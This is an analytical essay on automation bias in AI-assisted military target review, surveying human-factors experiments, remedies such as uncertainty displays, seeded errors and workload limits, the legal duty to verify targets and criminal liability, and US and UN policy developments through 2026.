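Fairly good evidence supports showing users a system's uncertainty. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly a simulator with an aid that advised them on ice buildup on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group stalled significantly less often.

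In a study of combat identification, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands (2009) gave 24 people an aid that identified friendly soldiers by their transponders and otherwise returned "unknown". Those who knew how often the aid failed relied on it more appropriately. The crew of USS Gettysburg lacked this information about the ship's IFF equipment.

Showing the age of the data seems just as sensible, but no comparable test with targeting staff appears to be public. Warnings are also easy to ignore, as senior commanders reportedly did before Minab. Kahn and colleagues describe a civilian example, Tesla's Autopilot. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016, had ignored several alerts. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent, but the update came with no training and drivers could largely disregard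 it. Regulators opened a new investigation four months later. Because another coloured label may achieve little, an out-of-date record should stop the approval until somebody has checked it.

Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, along with a design that delayed the advice and one that showed it only on request. Together, the three designs significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply explaining the advice. People most disliked the designs that worked best, so a military that chose its software by user satisfaction might reject them.

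Recording a judgement first can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried the method with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. The method suits decisions in which wrongly accepting the AI's advice does far more harm than wrongly rejecting it, as when the target may be a school. The West Point experiment cannot show how much recording a judgement first helps, because it had no group that saw the advice first.

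Explaining the AI's recommendations to reviewers is the most popular remedy, but one of the least reliable. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. In "Black Box Warfare", detailed information made participants less averse to the machine's advice but did not demonstrably make them better at spotting bad targets. An explanation is most useful when it gives the reviewer something to check elsewhere. For example, a reviewer who reads "listed as a depot in 2013, last checked in 2016" can look for newer information about the site, while "resembles known depots" gives them nothing to look up.

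### Practice, accountability and workload

People tend to stop looking for what they rarely find, and practice at finding deliberately planted errors addresses this. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback improved searching when targets became rare again.

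Practice also helps people who use automated aids, but only partly. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 students to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail in training checked it more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail, but the experience did not fully protect them from following a wrong diagnosis. Special training did not fully protect Skitka's students either.

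Planting errors in real work would also measure how well reviewers catch them. If 2 per cent of the targets sent to a team were deliberate mistakes, a team handling 350 cases a day would see about 210 of them in a month. That is enough to estimate the share it catches to within about six percentage points, a figure nobody has published for Maven. But a planted target could end up in a real strike plan, much as a test scenario reached NORAD's live screens in 1979. To prevent this, a separate system would have to remove each planted target once the reviewer had approved or rejected it. Forces that cannot guarantee its removal should plant errors only in exercises.

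The evidence on accountability is mixed, as Coco acknowledges. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference, although pilots who personally felt responsible checked more and made fewer errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later found, in 2000, that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. A commander who asks every morning how many targets the staff approved is holding them accountable for speed instead.

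The case for limiting each reviewer's workload rests on a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Participants steered a simulated aircraft, managed its fuel and watched an automated engine monitor. They caught only about a third of the monitor's failures when it had been steadily reliable, but nearly all of them when watching it was their only job. This result supports giving reviewers no other task at least as strongly as it supports giving them fewer cases.

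Override logs appear not to have been tested in controlled studies, but they are easy to keep and can expose reviewers who approve targets without properly checking them. If one target in 50 deserves refusal, a careful reviewer has less than a 2 per cent chance of approving 200 in a row. A long run of approvals might still mean that the system is unusually good, so the log should also record how long the reviewer spent and what other evidence they opened. Coco mentions a proposal that operators fully explain why they approved a machine's choice or decided not to veto it, which would make approval take more effort than a single click.

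The time costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Measure | Cost in time | Tested on soldiers? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty and age of data | A few seconds, unless an old record blocks approval | No; pilots and other volunteers for uncertainty |
| Own judgement first | As long as judging the case without the machine | Not against a comparison group |
| Explanations | Reading time, plus any checks they prompt | Yes, Israeli personnel, but not for catching errors |
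| Seeded errors | One extra case in 50, at a rate of 2 per cent | No; students and other volunteers |
| Accountability | Longer checks | No; students and airline pilots |
| Limit on cases | Fewer targets per reviewer | No; volunteers in a simulator |
| Logs with reasons | A minute or two per case | No controlled test |

Hardly any of these measures has been tried with military staff reviewing a realistic mix of correct and incorrect targets over several days. That experiment would be inexpensive by the standards of defence research. Until someone runs it, the best measures are those that directly supply one of the missing conditions, such as a second source of evidence or more time, because they depend least on how people react to a display.

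Giving reviewers more time would also require fewer people than it might seem. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. At half an hour per target, checking each day's targets would take 170 hours, or 22 people working eight-hour shifts, and Maven has more than 100,000 users. The true number would be higher, because some targets would need far more than half an hour and trained image analysts are scarce, but it would still be small compared with the rest of the operation.

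### The duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict already requires some of this. Under Article 57 of the 1977 first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it must "do everything feasible to verify" that its target is not civilian. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but governments widely accept the duty to verify as customary law, which binds these three states as well.

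"Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute and no link to the wider air picture. Centcom had years to look at the building in Minab, and a web search would have turned up the school's website. The same reliance on a database or a classification could therefore satisfy the duty in the first case and breach it in the second.

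The law allows commanders to use software, but a person must still make the legal judgement. The ICRC points out that commanders must assess information from all available sources, which a decision-support system can help them do. But it considers one system's output alone unlikely to be enough to classify something as a military objective.

A mistaken attack does not automatically break the rule, since people may reasonably believe something false. Whether it is reasonable to believe a machine depends partly on its accuracy in the present conditions and partly on the time and danger another check would have involved. Suppose a system's labels are right 95 per cent of the time. A commander may have good grounds to rely on a label if the only way to improve on that accuracy is to send soldiers into an enemy town. But if studying a recent photograph for five minutes would expose most of the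 remaining mistakes, the system's accuracy is a poor reason to skip that check.

Time pressure counts as a circumstance, but commanders create some of it themselves. A missile crew cannot choose when a missile arrives, but a staff that sets a quota of 1,000 buildings for the first day has chosen its pace. It seems wrong that an army could make verification unfeasible by planning more strikes than its people can check. Lawyers for a state would probably answer that surprise and mass have military value, and that the law allows commanders to weigh it. That may justify striking many targets early, but it is harder to see how it justifies including targets that nobody has checked.

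### When a mistake is a crime

A state is responsible if it breaches the duty to verify, but convicting a person usually requires proof of what that person knew or intended. Coco examines what happens when an operator approves a machine's mistake because of automation bias. The article mainly concerns supervised autonomous weapons, but in one of its two scenarios a person authorises the machine's choice of target, as the user of a decision-support system does.

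Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), attacking civilians is a war crime if the attacker meant to attack them and knew that they were civilians. An operator who attacks civilians after trusting an "enemy vehicle" label lacks that knowledge. The mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although a court may infer from a very unreasonable mistake that the operator is lying. Automation bias therefore works as a defence, however strong the bias.

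Some lawyers would treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. Coco doubts this would be enough to convict, because the prosecution would still have to prove intent to attack civilians, and the court has not adopted the idea.

A separate crime covers attacks on military targets that cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. To be guilty of it, the attacker must actually have judged the harm to be excessive. An officer whose software estimates that five people are in a house will not have judged whether 25 deaths would be excessive, so relying on a bad estimate can protect the officer from conviction.

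Other legal standards cover more conduct. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, which means seeing the risk of hitting civilians and going ahead anyway. Negligence, which a country could adopt in its own law on war crimes, covers a person who fails to see a risk that a reasonable person would have seen. The table applies these standards to three operators who approve an attack on a school.

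| Standard | Knows it is a school | Suspects it may be and approves anyway | Never considers the possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge (ICC) | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Recklessness | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Negligence | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty if a reasonable operator would have checked |

The UN mission found that the United States acted recklessly at Minab. Recklessness might not be enough for a conviction under the ICC's provision on attacking civilians, and the court could not ordinarily try the case because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. It claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine has joined.

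Because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, a reviewer who opens the file, has doubts and approves anyway is in a worse legal position than one who never opens it. Displays and logs can reduce this problem. If the screen shows that a record is ten years old and the log shows that the reviewer saw it, it is hard to believe that the reviewer never considered the risk. A cautious organisation might therefore prefer software that does not show the age of its records.

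Prosecuting the commander instead is also difficult. Commanders are responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but most lawyers think a machine cannot be a subordinate who commits a crime. If the human operator lacked the necessary knowledge, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Coco reports a minority view that would count the forbidden act alone as a crime for this purpose, but finds no support for it yet in practice or case law.

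Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence, or even liability without proof of fault, with lighter sentences than for intentional crimes. This might encourage more care, but it could also punish the wrong people. The lieutenant with 20 seconds did not choose the workload, write the label or set the quota. A negligence offence would be fairer if it also applied to those who set up an unworkable review, and if reviewers could defend themselves by showing that they lacked the time or the evidence. Otherwise commanders could use the lieutenant's signature to protect themselves.

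### Rules that cover weapons but not advice

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires the department to review autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that picks its own target, so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, explains that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence and recommends targets for a person to approve.

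They propose that the Pentagon extend the directive to such systems. A named individual would be accountable for each engagement, and people would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle. The system would keep logs and readable traces of its reasoning, and lawyers would assess it as they assess a new weapon. Naming one person would help investigators, since the Pentagon has still not said who approved the school as a target. But with a review at every stage, several people could end up checking the same file, and Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals. One review with separate evidence would probably be more useful than four without it. A readable trace is useful only if it reflects what the system actually did, so the memo specifies that traces must also be faithful.

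The 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative that more than 50 countries have endorsed, covers decision-support systems. It asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and it sets no minimum for time, evidence or training.

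The United Nations working draft on autonomous weapons also treats automation bias as something to detect and reduce. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, takes these references as a sign that governments increasingly recognise the problem. However, the talks concern weapons that select targets without human intervention, so their rules may not apply to a person approving a list from Maven. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options: adding decision-support systems to the existing talks, starting a separate process, or doing nothing specific. The first would save time but add another subject to talks in which negotiators already disagree about weapons.

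UN talks on autonomous weapons made limited progress in November 2026, when the UN weapons convention, which has 128 member states, held its five-yearly review conference in Geneva. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention decides by consensus. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Washington had proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

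The conference ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for government experts to write an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called it a "significant achievement", and the Red Cross, which regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate. If consensus fails again, those states could write a treaty elsewhere, as other states did for landmines, but the countries whose armies have the most advanced systems might not join.

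### Changes in American policy

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story published by NDTV, reports that the new text foresees a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and an appendix says automation does not replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

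Shifting the reviewer's role from initiating attacks to monitoring them changes what happens when the reviewer does nothing. At present, the target survives. If the software acts unless somebody stops it, a distracted reviewer lets the attack proceed, and the mistake becomes an omission error.

Directive 3000.09 may change too. In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told senators that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the enemy's capabilities and lessons from Iran, and gave autonomous mine-hunting and missile interception as examples. These are reasons to adapt the rules for weapons, not to extend them to decision-support systems. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, but no new version appears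 to be public. Defense Secretary Hegseth has also ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In October, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to add safeguards to the 2027 defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

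The House passed its version of the FY 2027 defence policy bill in July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would create a programme to record and correct AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. This could provide some of the missing data on errors if the Pentagon interprets "incident" broadly. A strike like the one on Minab might not count, since the software may have worked as designed on an old record. The committee's bill also included a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate's version stalled in July, and the final bill was still pending in October.

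### The case against slower review

Military planners have serious reasons to resist longer checks. A mobile missile launcher may stay in one place for only ten minutes, so a half-hour review would give it time to escape, and its next missile may kill soldiers or civilians. A force that reviews every target twice could lose the first days of a war to an opponent that skips review. According to the new doctrine, the speed of future wars and the enemy's own use of AI may require fully autonomous systems.

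Human intervention can also make things worse. Kahn cites F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the correct angle more reliably than they can. Kahn concludes that simply placing a human in the loop creates a false sense of security, and that forces should concentrate on testing, training and procedures. The catapult launch is a strong case for automation because the task is narrow, engineers can test it thousands of times, and failures are obvious at once, none of which is true of identifying a building from an old record.

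The argument from speed is strongest for missiles and other targets that appear suddenly. For these, most of the checking has to happen beforehand, through testing and limits on where and when a system may be used. The argument is much weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years. The ICRC notes that the US Army's guidance on preventing civilian casualties recognises the value of "tactical patience", or waiting for more information when the situation allows.

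A force can often review fixed targets thoroughly before a war and still strike quickly once it begins. Three analysts spending half an hour on each building could check 1,000 buildings in a month. Some of those checks would be weeks old by the time of the attack, so someone would need to recheck the buildings against recent images. At five minutes per building, 11 people could do this in one shift.
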